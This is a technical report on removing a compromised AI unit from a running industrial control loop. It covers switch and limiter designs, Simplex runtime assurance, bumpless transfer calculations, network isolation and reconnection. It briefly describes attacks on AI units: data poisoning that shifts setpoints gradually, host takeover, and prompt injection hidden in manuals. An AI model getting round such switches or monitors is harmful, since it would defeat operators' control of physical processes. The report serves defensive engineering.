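# Disconnecting a compromised AI unit from an industrial control loop: switching designs, alarms and severity levels

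## The AI unit in the control loop and how it can be compromised

Industrial control systems keep physical processes, such as oil refining, water treatment or power generation, at the values their operators want. The computers, networks and devices that do this are called operational technology (OT). Some plants have now added an AI unit, which recommends or sets values for the process. The unit consists of a machine-learning component, its host computer and its data links. An intruder who takes over the unit gains whatever influence it has over the plant. Staff may then want to disconnect it, which means removing that influence with a control switch, a network cut or both, while production continues.

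Very few published studies examine a compromised AI unit in a working plant. Most of the evidence comes from simulated plants and from attacks on ordinary controllers and sensors, and it applies to AI units only to the extent that they play the same role in the control loop.

### The loop and the layers around it

In a control loop that keeps a tank of liquid at 70 °C, a sensor measures the temperature and a controller compares the reading with the setpoint, the target value of 70. If the reading is 68, the controller opens a steam valve a little further, then closes it again as the liquid warms. According to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sensors in a control loop send measurements to a controller, which computes a command from an algorithm and a setpoint, and actuators (valves, switches, motors)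 carry out the command.

The algorithm is usually PID control, short for proportional, integral and derivative. With *e* for the error, the setpoint minus the reading, the signal to the valve is

u = K_P · e + K_I · ∫e dt + K_D · de/dt

so that, as Schöning, Riechmann and Pfisterer (2022), in *AI for Closed-Loop Control Systems*, put it, the controller acts on the present error, the past error and the likely future one. An engineer tunes three numbers. A neural network in the same place may have millions of adjustable weights, and Schöning and colleagues concede that nobody can test its behaviour completely.

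Loops can also be nested. For example, the temperature controller on the tank may send a setpoint to a second controller that regulates the flow of steam, instead of moving the valve itself. A large plant has many such loops in layers. At the bottom, programmable logic controllers (PLCs), which are small rugged computers, read the sensors and move the actuators. Above them, a distributed control system (DCS) oversees the whole site, sending setpoints to the local controllers and collecting data from them. Operators watch the process on screens, where they can also change setpoints or take manual control.

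The safety instrumented system (SIS) has its own sensors, logic and valves, and it shuts equipment down when a hard limit is reached, for instance by closing off the steam at 95 °C. NIST notes that an SIS is often fully independent of the control system but that some modern designs exchange data with it. A connected SIS is itself open to attack. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* (Cary and Cebul, 2020) describes how intruders reached one at a Saudi oil and gas plant in 2017. A mechanical relief valve with no network connection does not have that weakness.

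The SIS guards only the hard limits, and liquid that sits at 78 °C for a day may be ruined without coming near the shutdown point. A disconnection therefore has to preserve process integrity, which means that the process stays within its safety and quality limits and that its readings and commands can be trusted. Even a tank at 70 °C has lost its integrity if someone is falsifying its sensor. Koelemij (2026), a consultant with long experience in process automation, defines the related term "control integrity" in the essay *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process* as the ability to hold a process inside its intended boundaries even when data, timing or model behaviour have become doubtful. He adds that authentic data can still be too old for the decision at hand.

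### Where the AI unit sits, and what goes missing without it

Koelemij separates an AI system's capability (how well it predicts or optimises) from its authority (what it may change in the plant). Authority is more useful for planning a disconnection. It covers which variables the unit may write, over what range and how fast, and it grows as the unit moves from advising the operator to writing setpoints to driving actuators.

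An advisory unit on the tank might recommend 69 °C to save steam, and the operator decides whether to enter it. Most current industrial applications are of this kind, according to Koelemij. If the unit stops working, the loop should keep running with some loss of efficiency. However, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, warns that operators who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and may miss whatever the AI misses. Operators who have followed the unit's advice for three years could therefore find it harder to run the process without it.

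An AI unit that writes setpoints sends the value 69 directly to the temperature controller. If the unit goes offline, the controller keeps holding the last value it received. The process doesn't change abruptly, so losing a unit in this position is fairly easy to tolerate. However, an intruder may have set that last value, so someone has to restore a setpoint known to be good. Even a setpoint that nobody tampered with becomes outdated when the feed or the weather changes.

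An AI unit that drives the actuator computes the valve signal itself, so without it the valve stays put or moves to its default position until a conventional backup controller takes over. How long the process can wait varies; a large tank cools slowly, while a compressor may give its operators very little time. Schöning and colleagues sketch this arrangement, with a switch between the AI unit and the backup controller. They consider the backup controller easy to provide but find it hard to specify a rule for when to switch.

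Two designs in the same paper fall between these positions. In the first, a conventional controller computes the valve signal and the AI unit can adjust it only within a fixed band. Engineers know the unit's maximum influence in advance, so they can test the design against safety requirements, and removing the unit returns the adjustment to zero. In the second, a neural network retunes the three PID numbers while the plant runs. Schöning and colleagues advise against this for time-critical and safety-critical processes because the range of possible behaviour is too large to simulate. Retuning also complicates disconnection, since the remaining controller may still be using the network's last tuning.

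Language models have begun to appear in research designs for these roles. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) reported a language-model controller that performed about as well as PID control. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes a later framework that limits the model to proposing recovery actions after a fault, and an external validator checks each proposal before it is carried out in the plant. CISA is more cautious, saying that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. In its survey of uses, language models mostly stay in the business network and work on exported data, while the AI closer to the machinery consists mainly of predictive models. However, Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment* reports that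 suppliers now build AI directly into control systems.

### Routes of compromise

An intruder can reach the process through an AI unit in several ways, and they differ in how much a disconnection achieves.

**Falsified inputs.** An attacker can feed false readings to an AI unit that is working as designed. Cary and Cebul call this indirect manipulation and give the example of a pipeline controller that receives false pressure readings and raises the real pressure beyond the safe level. *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) demonstrated the effect on a simulated chemical plant, the Tennessee Eastman process, which is a standard test model with six safety limits. The simulated attacker could see every measurement and, by adding calculated errors to the readings, could drive the reactor pressure to an unsafe state.

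Removing the AI unit does not end this harm, because the backup controller reads the same sensors. If the tank's sensor reads eight degrees low, a healthy PID controller will heat the liquid to 78 °C and display 70 °C. But AI units often use more sensors than the controllers they replace, and disconnection does work if the false reading comes from a sensor that only the AI unit uses. The staff therefore need to know which sensors the AI unit and the backup controller share. Experiments on telling a bad sensor from a bad controller are directly relevant to deciding whether to disconnect the AI unit.

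**A tampered model or tampered training data.** An intruder may alter the model itself or corrupt its training data, which is called data poisoning. Koelemij describes how this could look in operation, with setpoints creeping and margins shrinking in steps that each seem plausible on their own. He argues from engineering experience, not measurement, but his account fits what a unit that writes setpoints can do. Disconnecting the unit stops it from writing more bad values but does not undo those already written, whether they are setpoints, tuning numbers or alarm limits. A model restored from backup may also be corrupted if the poisoning began before the backup was made.

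An intruder who controls the AI unit's host computer can replace the model's output, so the quality of the model hardly matters. A switch that makes the plant ignore that output stops the harm done through it, but the computer remains on the network and can serve as a base for reaching other machines. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* covers an August 2026 advisory in which US agencies described attackers moving onward from a first PLC with tools that resembled legitimate monitoring software. Those attacks did not involve an AI unit's host, but the same risk applies. A compromised host therefore needs to be cut off from the network as well as the control loop, and even both measures do not protect machines the intruder has already reached.

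**A compromised link or vendor connection.** Some AI products need a constant connection to the supplier's cloud. CISA advises plants to push data out to such systems without giving them standing inbound access. The same August advisory, as Infosecurity Magazine reports, warned that contractors may have remote access to PLCs without the plant's owner realising the equipment is exposed. Figures for plants are lacking, but 13% of businesses in a 2025 IBM study, cited by Food Engineering, reported breaches involving their AI models or applications, most commonly through compromised applications, interfaces or plug-ins in the supply chain. Cutting the link ends the harm if the link serves only the AI unit. If a vendor connection also reaches the PLCs, an intruder can still use it after the unit is disconnected.

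AI units built on language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in text the model will read, such as a maintenance note or a supplier's manual, and the model acts on it. Disconnecting the unit stops the model from acting but does not remove the text, which will have the same effect when staff restart the unit or connect another model to the same documents.

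### Intrusion, drift and ordinary faults

An AI unit can also go wrong without an intruder. Models lose accuracy as the plant moves away from the conditions in their training data, which engineers call model drift. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026), a paper on network traffic, distinguishes two forms. In data drift, familiar behaviour becomes more or less frequent; for the tank, that might mean more cold mornings than the training data contained. In concept drift, the relationship between the inputs and the correct output changes, as when scale builds up on the heating coil and the same valve opening gives less heat. Concept drift is harder to notice because the incoming data can look unchanged while the model's answers have become wrong. A drifted unit and a tampered one may both produce slightly odd setpoints on the operator's screen.

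Equipment faults cause the same confusion. *On the Feasibility of Distinguishing Between Process Disturbances and Intrusions* (2017) again used the Tennessee Eastman model, comparing the loss of a raw material feed with an attacker's command to close the valve on that feed. Both events began at the tenth hour. The flow reading dropped abruptly in both cases, and the curves were almost identical.

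Ahsan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis*, explain that a better alarm alone is not enough, because anomaly detectors register abnormal behaviour without identifying its cause. Working on distributed energy systems such as solar panels and batteries, they argue that analysts must combine physical measurements with software logs, and that operators who mistake an attack for a fault often respond ineffectively. Industry teams do the combined analysis slowly and largely by hand. Ahsan and colleagues automated part of it and tested their method on five case studies, one of them chosen to explore how it could identify the wrong cause. Five case studies are a small sample, and the method examines incidents after they have happened.

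The remedy depends on the cause. Operators should remove a drifted unit from the loop, but they do not need to hurry much or isolate the network. Removing the unit does not help if the problem is a stuck valve or a broken shared sensor. But operators may have only minutes to act, and the analysis may take far longer, so they will often have to decide whether to disconnect the unit before anyone knows what happened.

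### Cutting too late, or for nothing

Delay in detecting a compromise is most dangerous where the AI unit has the most authority. CISA urges caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators become aware of them. A slow attack may also bring the process close to its limits before anyone notices, leaving little room for error when the backup controller takes over.

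Disconnecting the AI unit at the first suspicion is also unsafe as a default. Many industrial processes run continuously, and NIST notes that plants must often schedule outages days or weeks ahead and that restarting a component, the usual remedy in office IT, is generally unacceptable. If the backup controller's first command differs sharply from the AI unit's last one, the valve jumps and disturbs a healthy process. Manual operation, the next fallback, is difficult to sustain. In a SANS Institute survey that The IT Nerd cited in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026), only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours. Losing one AI unit with a sound backup controller is much less serious than having to run the plant manually, but a hasty network cut can disconnect other equipment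 along with the AI unit.

Each of the two errors also makes the other more likely. Cary and Cebul note that attackers could deliberately generate false alarms to weaken operators' response to the real one. A crew that has disturbed a healthy plant twice because of false alarms will probably wait longer the third time.

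## Engineering designs and official guidance: cutting the AI unit out of a running loop

Operators have less reason to hesitate to disconnect a suspect AI unit if doing so won't disturb the process. Whether the process stays undisturbed depends on choices engineers made when they installed the unit, such as which controller takes over and where the switch sits. Government agencies have told plants to prepare for disconnection but have left the design to them. The detailed designs come mostly from research on aircraft, robots and laboratory rigs, where engineers also wanted to use a controller that nobody could fully verify.

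### What guidance and law require

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and eight partner agencies includes five points relevant to disconnection. Owners should set thresholds at which the plant defaults to non-AI systems, for example when the unit's output falls below performance or safety limits. Every process that uses an AI unit needs a failsafe that reverts to traditional automation or manual control. Safety and incident-response procedures should cover how to bypass or replace the unit. Supplier contracts should specify when AI features can be switched off and give the operator control of that decision. The unit should have no standing inbound access to the OT network.

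The guidance is voluntary and gives no numbers or procedure. A plant must still decide how far the output may stray, how fast the backup controller must take over and who may give the order. The agencies' example of a threshold concerns poor performance, but an intruder may keep the unit performing normally for weeks. CISA separately asks owners to add steps for malicious activity against an AI system to their incident response plans. A plant could therefore have one plan for a bad model and another for an intruder, although its operators would use the same switch in both cases.

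The European Union's AI Act makes similar duties binding, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI systems used as safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Article 14 requires providers to design such systems so that the people overseeing them can override their output and bring them to a halt in a safe state, using a "stop" button or a similar procedure. Article 15 requires robustness against errors and resilience against attacks such as data poisoning, and mentions backup or fail-safe plans as one way to achieve robustness. In a running loop, a stop button is little use unless another controller takes over the valve. An AI unit that only adjusts a setpoint to save steam may not count as a safety component, in which case neither article applies.

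The high-risk duties are not yet in force. The amending law, the Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The earlier date applies to the uses the Act itself lists, including critical infrastructure, and the later one to AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law.

IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems (SIS) in the process industries, also requires the ordinary control system to be separate from the SIS, and independent enough that it cannot compromise the SIS's function, unless the owner qualifies the control system to the same safety standard. An AI unit belongs on the control side and should have no means of writing to the SIS's logic, shutdown limits or bypass settings. A botched disconnection on the heated tank then leads at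 worst to a shutdown at 95 °C, because the SIS shuts off the steam whatever the AI unit, the switch and the backup controller are doing. The SIS is a poor choice for the disconnection switch itself because it protects the plant by stopping the process.

### A switch, or a limit on the unit's influence

The simplest design is a switch between the AI unit and the backup controller. Schöning and colleagues suggest that it could act on thresholds. On the tank, it might select the backup controller whenever the temperature leaves the range from 67 to 73 °C. The switch, the backup controller and the sensors that feed them all have to be trustworthy. The plant loses no performance while the AI unit is in control, and after the switch it runs as well as it did before the AI unit was installed. The weakness is that a temperature threshold triggers the switch only after the temperature has left the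 range.

The alternative is to limit what the unit can do. In Schöning and colleagues' bounded design, the unit can correct a conventional controller's output only within a fixed band. If the band is 5 percentage points either way and the conventional controller sets a valve opening of 46%, the AI unit can move it only between 41% and 51%. Operators must still be able to trust the conventional controller and the limiter, and the plant loses any savings that would need a larger correction.

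Removing a bounded unit can still cause a bump. Suppose the unit has been adding 5 percentage points for an hour. The conventional controller will have lowered its own share to 41% to keep the tank at 70 °C, so when the unit is disconnected, the valve drops from 46% to 41% and the controller has to open it again. The width of the band also limits the size of this disturbance. A band doesn't restrict how quickly the correction may change, so the limiter needs a rate limit as well.

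The limit can also tighten as danger approaches. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built a small rover whose neural network steered it down a corridor. A separate program capped the rover's speed at 1.5 metres per second near a wall and at 1 metre per second when it got closer. If the rover got closer still, the program stopped it, and a person had to acknowledge the stop before the network could drive again. To imitate an attack, the researchers doubled the network's maximum output from 1 metre per second to 2. The program cut the excess speed in the bends and wherever the rover drifted towards a wall, and the rover finished its course without an emergency stop. The researchers concede that this might not count as a proper cyber-attack, but the test does show a limiter on a real machine containing an output that the network's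 designers never intended.

### The Simplex architecture

In the mid-1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, published the Simplex architecture, a way to use a complex controller without verifying it. A decision module monitors the process and switches to a simple, verified standby controller before the complex one can cause harm. Sha described the architecture again in the 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*.

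*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the reasoning with a sorting example. Suppose a slow sorting program is proven correct and a fast one is not. The computer runs the fast one with a time limit, checks that the result is in order (which is quick), and uses the slow program if the check fails or time runs out. The combination is always correct, however bad the fast program is. A controller's commands are harder to check, because nobody may know the correct valve position at a given moment. The decision module therefore checks only whether the simple controller could still stabilise the process after the command, and lets the command through if it could.

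The backup controller can be much less capable than the AI unit. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that Simplex does not require the two controllers to have equivalent functions, and describes the AI controller's authority as conditional on a runtime monitor. On the tank, the backup only has to hold a safe temperature and does not need to save steam.

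The drawback is that the AI unit has to stay within conditions from which the backup could still recover. Sha's in-service example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. While the sophisticated controller is in use, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions in which the secondary one could keep it stable. This rule would reduce the savings from an AI unit that achieves them by running close to a limit. The loss grows if engineers can only estimate the recoverable range cautiously.

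According to Sha, the guarantee holds only if faults in the complex component cannot corrupt the simple controller or the switching software, the simple controller runs on time, and it works correctly despite every fault the designers have assumed. The first condition matters most after an intrusion, because an intruder, unlike an ordinary software fault, can deliberately target the switch.

Some later designs soften the all-or-nothing switch. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) replaces it with a weighted sum of the two controllers' outputs. This may suit a unit that is merely uncertain, but if the unit is compromised, any weight above zero leaves the intruder some influence. If the unit's output is 90%, the backup's is 46% and the unit's weight is 0.3, the valve goes to about 59%. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions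 of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes blended designs as difficult to certify formally and treats plain Simplex as the better fit for real-time systems with little computing power.

### Keeping the switch out of the intruder's reach

Early Simplex designs ran the complex controller, the backup and the decision module on the same computer, so an intruder with administrator rights could alter all three. *S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) adapted the design to counter malware after the Stuxnet worm had reprogrammed industrial controllers while showing operators normal readings. An earlier version had already moved the backup and the decision module to a separate chip. *S3A* had this trusted hardware monitor the untrusted computer as well as the process. In a prototype that balanced an inverted pendulum, the hardware could detect changes as small as 0.6 microseconds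 in the control program's running time.

The separation carries over to AI units better than the timing check does. Mohan and colleagues rely on simple control programs that take almost the same time on every cycle. In a pendulum experiment by Nesti and colleagues, the round trip through a neural network running under Linux took from 0.29 to 3.98 milliseconds. A change of 0.6 microseconds would be too small to detect against that variation.

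Nesti and colleagues instead ran their neural network and safety functions on one chip, separated by a hypervisor, a thin layer of software that divides a computer into isolated parts. In the pendulum version, the AI side had no direct access to any sensor or motor. It received measurements from the safe side and sent back a proposed command, which the safe side could ignore. *CyFence* (Longari, Pozone and colleagues, 2025) likewise uses a protected area of the processor to check the controller's behaviour.

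These arrangements save hardware, but the plant has to trust the hypervisor or the processor's protection. They would also fall short of the strictest official standard. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026) defines physical separation as sharing no active infrastructure, including computing hardware, with other networks. The guidance covers separating vital systems from business networks and does not address AI units. But a plant that runs its AI unit and its backup controller as separate virtual machines on the same server relies on software to keep an intruder out of the backup.

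In most plants, the natural place for the switch is the PLC or DCS that already writes to the valve. An "AI off" button in the supplier's software is not enough if it works by sending a request to the compromised host, even though it might satisfy the contract terms that CISA recommends. The AI unit's host must also have no route to the engineering workstation where staff can change the switch logic. If the PLC itself may be compromised, only a hard-wired selector or a manual valve remains out of the attacker's reach.

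### Redundant controllers and voting

Another approach is to run several controllers at once and combine their outputs by voting. If three controllers output valve openings of 46%, 47% and 90%, a selector that takes the middle value sends 47%, and nobody has to identify the faulty controller first. This works well against random hardware failures. Sha reports that the Boeing 777 uses "triple-triple" redundancy for that purpose.

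Voting protects much less against a compromise. Three copies of the same tampered model will all output 90%. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) says more generally that replication remains vulnerable to correlated and design-level faults, which are common in learning-enabled components. Three different controllers would avoid a shared model, but if two of them are conventional, they will outvote the AI unit whenever it departs from conventional practice, and those departures are where its benefit lies. All three would also accept the same falsified sensor reading. Voting relies on a trustworthy voter and independent controllers, and it adds hardware and maintenance costs.

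*Systemization of Knowledge* (2025) describes BFT++, a variant that staggers the controllers in time. The primary controller receives each input immediately, and the backup receives it after a short delay. If a malicious input crashes the primary, the backup discards that input before processing it and takes over. The physical process has enough inertia to continue through the gap in control. The backup takes over only after a visible failure, so it would not replace a poisoned model that recommends 78 °C without crashing.

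Judging from the structure of the designs, the combination with the fewest weak points against an intruder who may control the AI unit is a bounded unit with a conventional backup and a switch on separate hardware. The bound limits the harm before detection, and the switch then ends the unit's influence. The experiments behind these designs used pendulums, rovers and other small systems, and mostly tested accidental errors. None involved disconnecting a compromised AI unit from a continuous industrial process.

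### A disconnection sequence

No published procedure covers disconnecting a compromised AI unit from start to finish. The following sequence is a synthesis, and each step is marked as either having a published basis or being inferred from the designs and ordinary control practice.

1. Withdraw the unit's write permission inside the control system. A selector in the PLC or DCS stops accepting the unit's values from the next control cycle, even if the unit keeps sending them. *Published basis:* the Simplex designs do the equivalent. Applying it to write permission in a plant is an inference.

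2. Put the loop on a value known to be good. Staff restore a setpoint from before the suspected intrusion, or one that suits present conditions, and move to it gradually if a sudden change would disturb the process. *Partly published:* CISA asks plants to maintain a known good state. The hold or ramp is an inference.

3. Initialise the backup controller so that its first command matches the valve position the process should have. *Inference* from ordinary control practice.

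4. Confirm that the backup has control. The measured valve position should follow the backup's commands, and the temperature should respond as expected. A message on the screen that the switch has operated is not enough. *Inference.*

5. Cut the AI unit's network link at a point prepared in advance, and check that the cut is complete. *Published basis:* the Australian Signals Directorate's advice, which concerns the isolation of whole OT networks.

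6. Preserve the logs and the model. Staff copy the unit's inputs, outputs, model files and settings before anyone restarts or reinstalls the host. *Partly published:* CISA asks for the logging. Copying the model and delaying the restart are inferences.

7. Notify the people affected, including security staff, the supplier and any neighbouring plant that exchanges data with the unit. Legal duties to report depend on the incident's severity. *Partly published:* the Australian Signals Directorate tells operators to work through the effects of isolation with their partners beforehand.

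8. Reconnect only after checks on the model, the host, the link and everything the unit wrote. *Partly published:* the basis is set out under reconnection below.

The number of steps needed depends on the unit's place in the loop. If the unit only gives advice, the crew can stop following it, review the values they recently entered on its recommendation and go straight to cutting its network connection. If the unit writes setpoints, the ordinary controller is still running the valve, so the crew usually has time to choose a new setpoint. If the unit drives the valve directly, the first three steps have to happen within one control cycle, so engineers must automate them and keep the backup ready at all times.

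### Bumpless transfer in numbers

The backup controller's first command depends largely on its integral term, which adds up past errors. A controller that has not been running the loop has either no record of those errors or a misleading one.

In the tank example, the setpoint is 70 °C, the reading is 68 °C and the valve is 46% open, so the error is 2 °C. A backup that uses proportional and integral control might have K_P at 4 percentage points per °C and K_I at 0.01 points per °C for each second. The proportional part of its command is then 4 × 2 = 8 points. If the integral term starts at zero, the backup sets the valve to 8% and nearly shuts off the steam to a tank that is already too cool.

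Leaving the backup to run idle can be just as bad. If it has been adding up the same 2 °C error for an hour while the AI unit held the valve, its integral term has grown by 0.01 × 2 × 3,600 = 72 points, and its first command would be 80%.

For a bumpless transfer, the control system works backwards from the position the valve already has:

integral term = valve position − K_P · e = 46 − 8 = 38

Dividing 38 by K_I gives a stored error sum of 3,800 °C-seconds. The backup's first command is then 8 + 38 = 46%, so the valve does not move. If the error stays at 2 °C, the integral term raises the opening by about 1.2 points a minute, which the process can absorb. (A controller with a derivative term also subtracts that term before dividing.) A well-designed backup repeats this calculation on every cycle while it waits. It should take the valve position from the valve's own sensor, because the AI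 unit's report of its last command may be false.

After an intrusion, an ordinary bumpless transfer preserves the intruder's last output. If the unit has just opened the valve to 90%, the same formula gives an integral term of 82, and the backup starts with the valve still at 90%. If the tank needs only about 45% to stay at 70 °C, the integral term is 37 points too high. Even with the liquid 5 °C too hot, the term falls by only 0.05 points a second, so removing the excess takes more than 12 minutes.

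The backup should start from a trusted valve position. If records from before the suspected intrusion show that 46% was right for these conditions, the control system sets the integral term to 38 and moves the valve from 90% to 46% at a controlled rate, which takes 22 seconds at 2 percentage points a second. The ramp should start from a frozen copy of the unit's last value, because blending out the live signal would let the intruder keep influencing the valve during the ramp. If nobody knows when the intrusion began, a table of normal valve positions for each production rate is safer than recent history.

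Setpoints need similar care. If an intruder has raised the tank's setpoint to 78 °C and the liquid has reached it, returning the setpoint to 70 °C in one step changes the proportional term by 32 points. Lowering it by 1 °C a minute spreads that change over eight minutes but keeps the liquid hot for longer. Process engineers have to choose between these options for each loop in advance, because the crew will not have time to do so during an incident.

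### Why the order matters

Pulling the network cable first is quick, but the loop then does whatever its controller does by default when data stops arriving, and the crew may not know what that is. The controller may keep the last value, or the valve may close. Pulling the cable may also remove something the backup needs. The Australian Signals Directorate lists common dependencies between OT and other systems, including time synchronisation, login and name services, shared storage and shared virtual-machine hosts. A backup controller that reads a sensor through the AI unit's host, for example, would fail when the plant needed it.

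Withdrawing write permission has fewer side effects than cutting the network link. It affects only the AI unit, and the crew can reverse it in seconds if the suspicion proves wrong, so operators can do it on weaker evidence. But it leaves the intruder on the network. If there are signs that the intruder is reaching other machines or restoring the unit's permission, staff should immediately cut the link and transfer control at the same time. This is possible only if engineers have already tested how the loop behaves when it loses the link.

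**Holding the last value.** Many control systems keep the last valid value when a signal is lost. This is often the least disturbing choice for a few seconds on a slow process, provided the value is trusted. It becomes unsafe if the intruder chose the value or if the process needs continuous correction. Suppose a tank receives 10 cubic metres of liquid an hour and its outlet valve is held at a position that releases 9. If the tank has 5 cubic metres of free space, it overflows in five hours, even though every signal in the loop is steady. A reactor that produces its own heat can run out of cooling much sooner. A hold therefore needs a time limit, after which the backup takes over.

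**A lost heartbeat.** A heartbeat is a counter or timestamp that the AI unit sends at regular intervals to show that it is still working. If the heartbeat stops, the control system should switch to the backup controller, or alert the operator if the unit is only advisory, without tripping the whole plant. Nesti and colleagues used a version of this in their pendulum. Every 2 milliseconds, the safety monitor checked whether the neural network had delivered a fresh message, and treated a late one as a reason to switch. A chemical process can usually wait longer, for example for three missed signals at one-second intervals. The timestamp should be part of the command itself, because a separate heartbeat program may keep running after the model has frozen.

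The AI unit should not regain control automatically when its heartbeat returns. Otherwise, an unreliable link or an intruder could make the loop switch back and forth, disturbing the process each time. A normal heartbeat is also no evidence that the unit is healthy, because an intruder who controls the host can keep sending it.

### Preparing and checking the network cut

The Australian Signals Directorate gives the most detailed official advice on network isolation. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on isolating vital systems* names agencies in New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States as partners in the advice. The directorate recommends isolating systems in stages, with the criteria for each stage fixed in advance. In its example, a fictitious electricity company first disables access for remote workers, then disables remote access from its own premises.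 It then separates OT from all other networks, cuts the less important links between OT networks, and finally isolates its vital systems completely.

Disconnecting one AI unit is a smaller step than any of the later stages, but it can follow the same method, in which the plant identifies the connection, establishes how to cut it and writes down the condition for doing so. The plant may have to go further if the vendor's link also reaches other equipment. It should keep a paper copy of the plan, since an intruder may make the electronic one unavailable. The directorate also warns that testing the isolation of one system alone may not reveal every dependency, and recommends periodic tests that isolate all vital systems together.

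How the AI unit is disconnected also matters. The directorate rates virtual networks (VLANs), which separate traffic by configuring shared equipment, as minimally effective and suitable only as an interim measure. It also warns that attackers may exploit central software that manages many network devices. If the AI unit's link can be cut only through such software, an intruder who gains access to the software can restore the link. A dedicated cable or port that staff can physically disconnect avoids this problem.

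After the cut, the directorate wants staff to inspect the routing tables, which show where network traffic can go, and to regularly test whether machines on one side can still reach the other. On an AI unit, those checks should include wireless adapters, a supplier's mobile modem and any second network port. A data diode, a one-way device, may let process data keep flowing out for monitoring. But the directorate notes that a badly installed diode can disrupt operations, for instance by dropping the handshakes that some connections need.

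### Reconnecting the unit

The research designs differ on how a rejected controller should return. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) write in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the original Simplex architecture kept a rejected controller disabled until someone re-enabled it by hand. They considered this a limitation and designed an automatic return. Their simulated rover handed control to the backup if the neural network's next command would leave too little room to brake. At its top speed of 0.8 metres per second, the rover needed 0.2 metres to stop, plus a safety distance of 0.2 metres and a small allowance, or 0.41 metres in all. The network regained control only when the nearest obstacle was at least 0.81 metres away. The gap between the two distances kept the rover from switching rapidly between controllers.

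While the backup drove, the network ran in "shadow mode", proposing commands that the rover did not carry out, and a training program corrected its mistakes. After about 71,000 updates, this retraining had reduced the number of test runs in which the network on its own proposed an unsafe command from 100 to 8 out of 1,000.

Automatic return is sensible for a controller that makes ordinary errors, but not for a compromised one. The test for return checks the state of the process, which can be healthy under the backup controller while the intruder is still present. Continued training is also risky, because the intruder may be able to influence the data. After a suspected intrusion, the plant should freeze the model and require a named person to approve its return, as in the original Simplex. Automatic return can remain for cases such as a brief timing fault, provided the control system can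 distinguish them from an intrusion. If it cannot, the plant should treat the fault as a suspected intrusion.

Before that approval, staff need to find where the intruder got in and close the route, then rebuild the host from a trusted source. They should compare the model with a copy that predates the intrusion and is stored where the host could not alter it. If poisoning may have begun before that copy was made, they have to retrain the model on data that someone has checked. They also have to review every value the unit wrote and any documents it reads.

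Isolation creates its own risks, and the Australian Signals Directorate asks operators to account for them when reconnecting. Isolated systems miss security patches, and staff who move files by USB stick can carry malicious code into them. A unit that was clean when disconnected may therefore need patching and scanning before operators reconnect it.

Staff can reconnect the unit by reversing the order of the disconnection. They first restore the network link, with write permission still withdrawn, and run the unit in shadow mode, comparing its recommendations with what the backup controller and the operators do. They then give it a narrow band of authority and widen the band as it performs well. CISA's advice to test AI systems outside production first supports the early stages; the gradual return of authority is an inference. Shadow mode may not reveal that an intruder has altered the model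 to misbehave only under rare conditions, because the unit can look normal until those conditions occur. This is a reason to keep the unit within a band permanently, even after it has passed every check.

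## Mathematical results: whether the switch comes in time

Switching to a sound backup controller protects the plant only if the switch happens while the backup can still recover the process. Researchers in runtime assurance, the field that grew out of the Simplex design, have worked out how to find the last moment to switch. Their proofs depend on assumptions that an intruder may be able to break.

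### Safe states and recoverable states

The state of a process consists of the values that determine what it does next, such as its temperatures, levels, flows and concentrations. The safe set contains every state in which all of these are within their limits. The recoverable set is smaller and contains only the states from which the backup controller, using the plant's real valves and pumps, can keep the process within its limits from then on.

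Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, illustrate the difference with a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. The car has not hit anything, so it is still within its limits, but no braking can save it. For a car at speed v and distance d from the wall, with a maximum braking rate a, the recoverable states are those where

v² ≤ 2·a·d

With brakes that take off 8 metres per second every second, a car 25 metres from the wall can recover from any speed up to 20 metres per second. (Terms vary: Hobbs and colleagues call the larger set the "constraint set" and reserve "safe set" for the smaller one.)

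*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) calls it a common error to treat the safe set as identical to the set of states from which the backup can keep the process safe. A monitor that waits for the process to reach the edge of the safe set will switch too late for the backup to keep it from leaving.

The recoverable set depends on the backup controller. The backup can be simpler than the AI unit, but Al-Eryani requires it to have more power over the actuators, since otherwise it may be unable to undo what the AI unit did. If the AI unit can open a heating valve fully while the backup can open the cooling valve only halfway, the recoverable set may be very small.

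### The switching rule

The rule that follows from these definitions is to disconnect the AI unit before any output it could give during the next delay can carry the plant out of the recoverable set. The rule assumes the worst output the unit can give, so it covers both intruders and software faults, and nobody has to predict what the unit will do or why.

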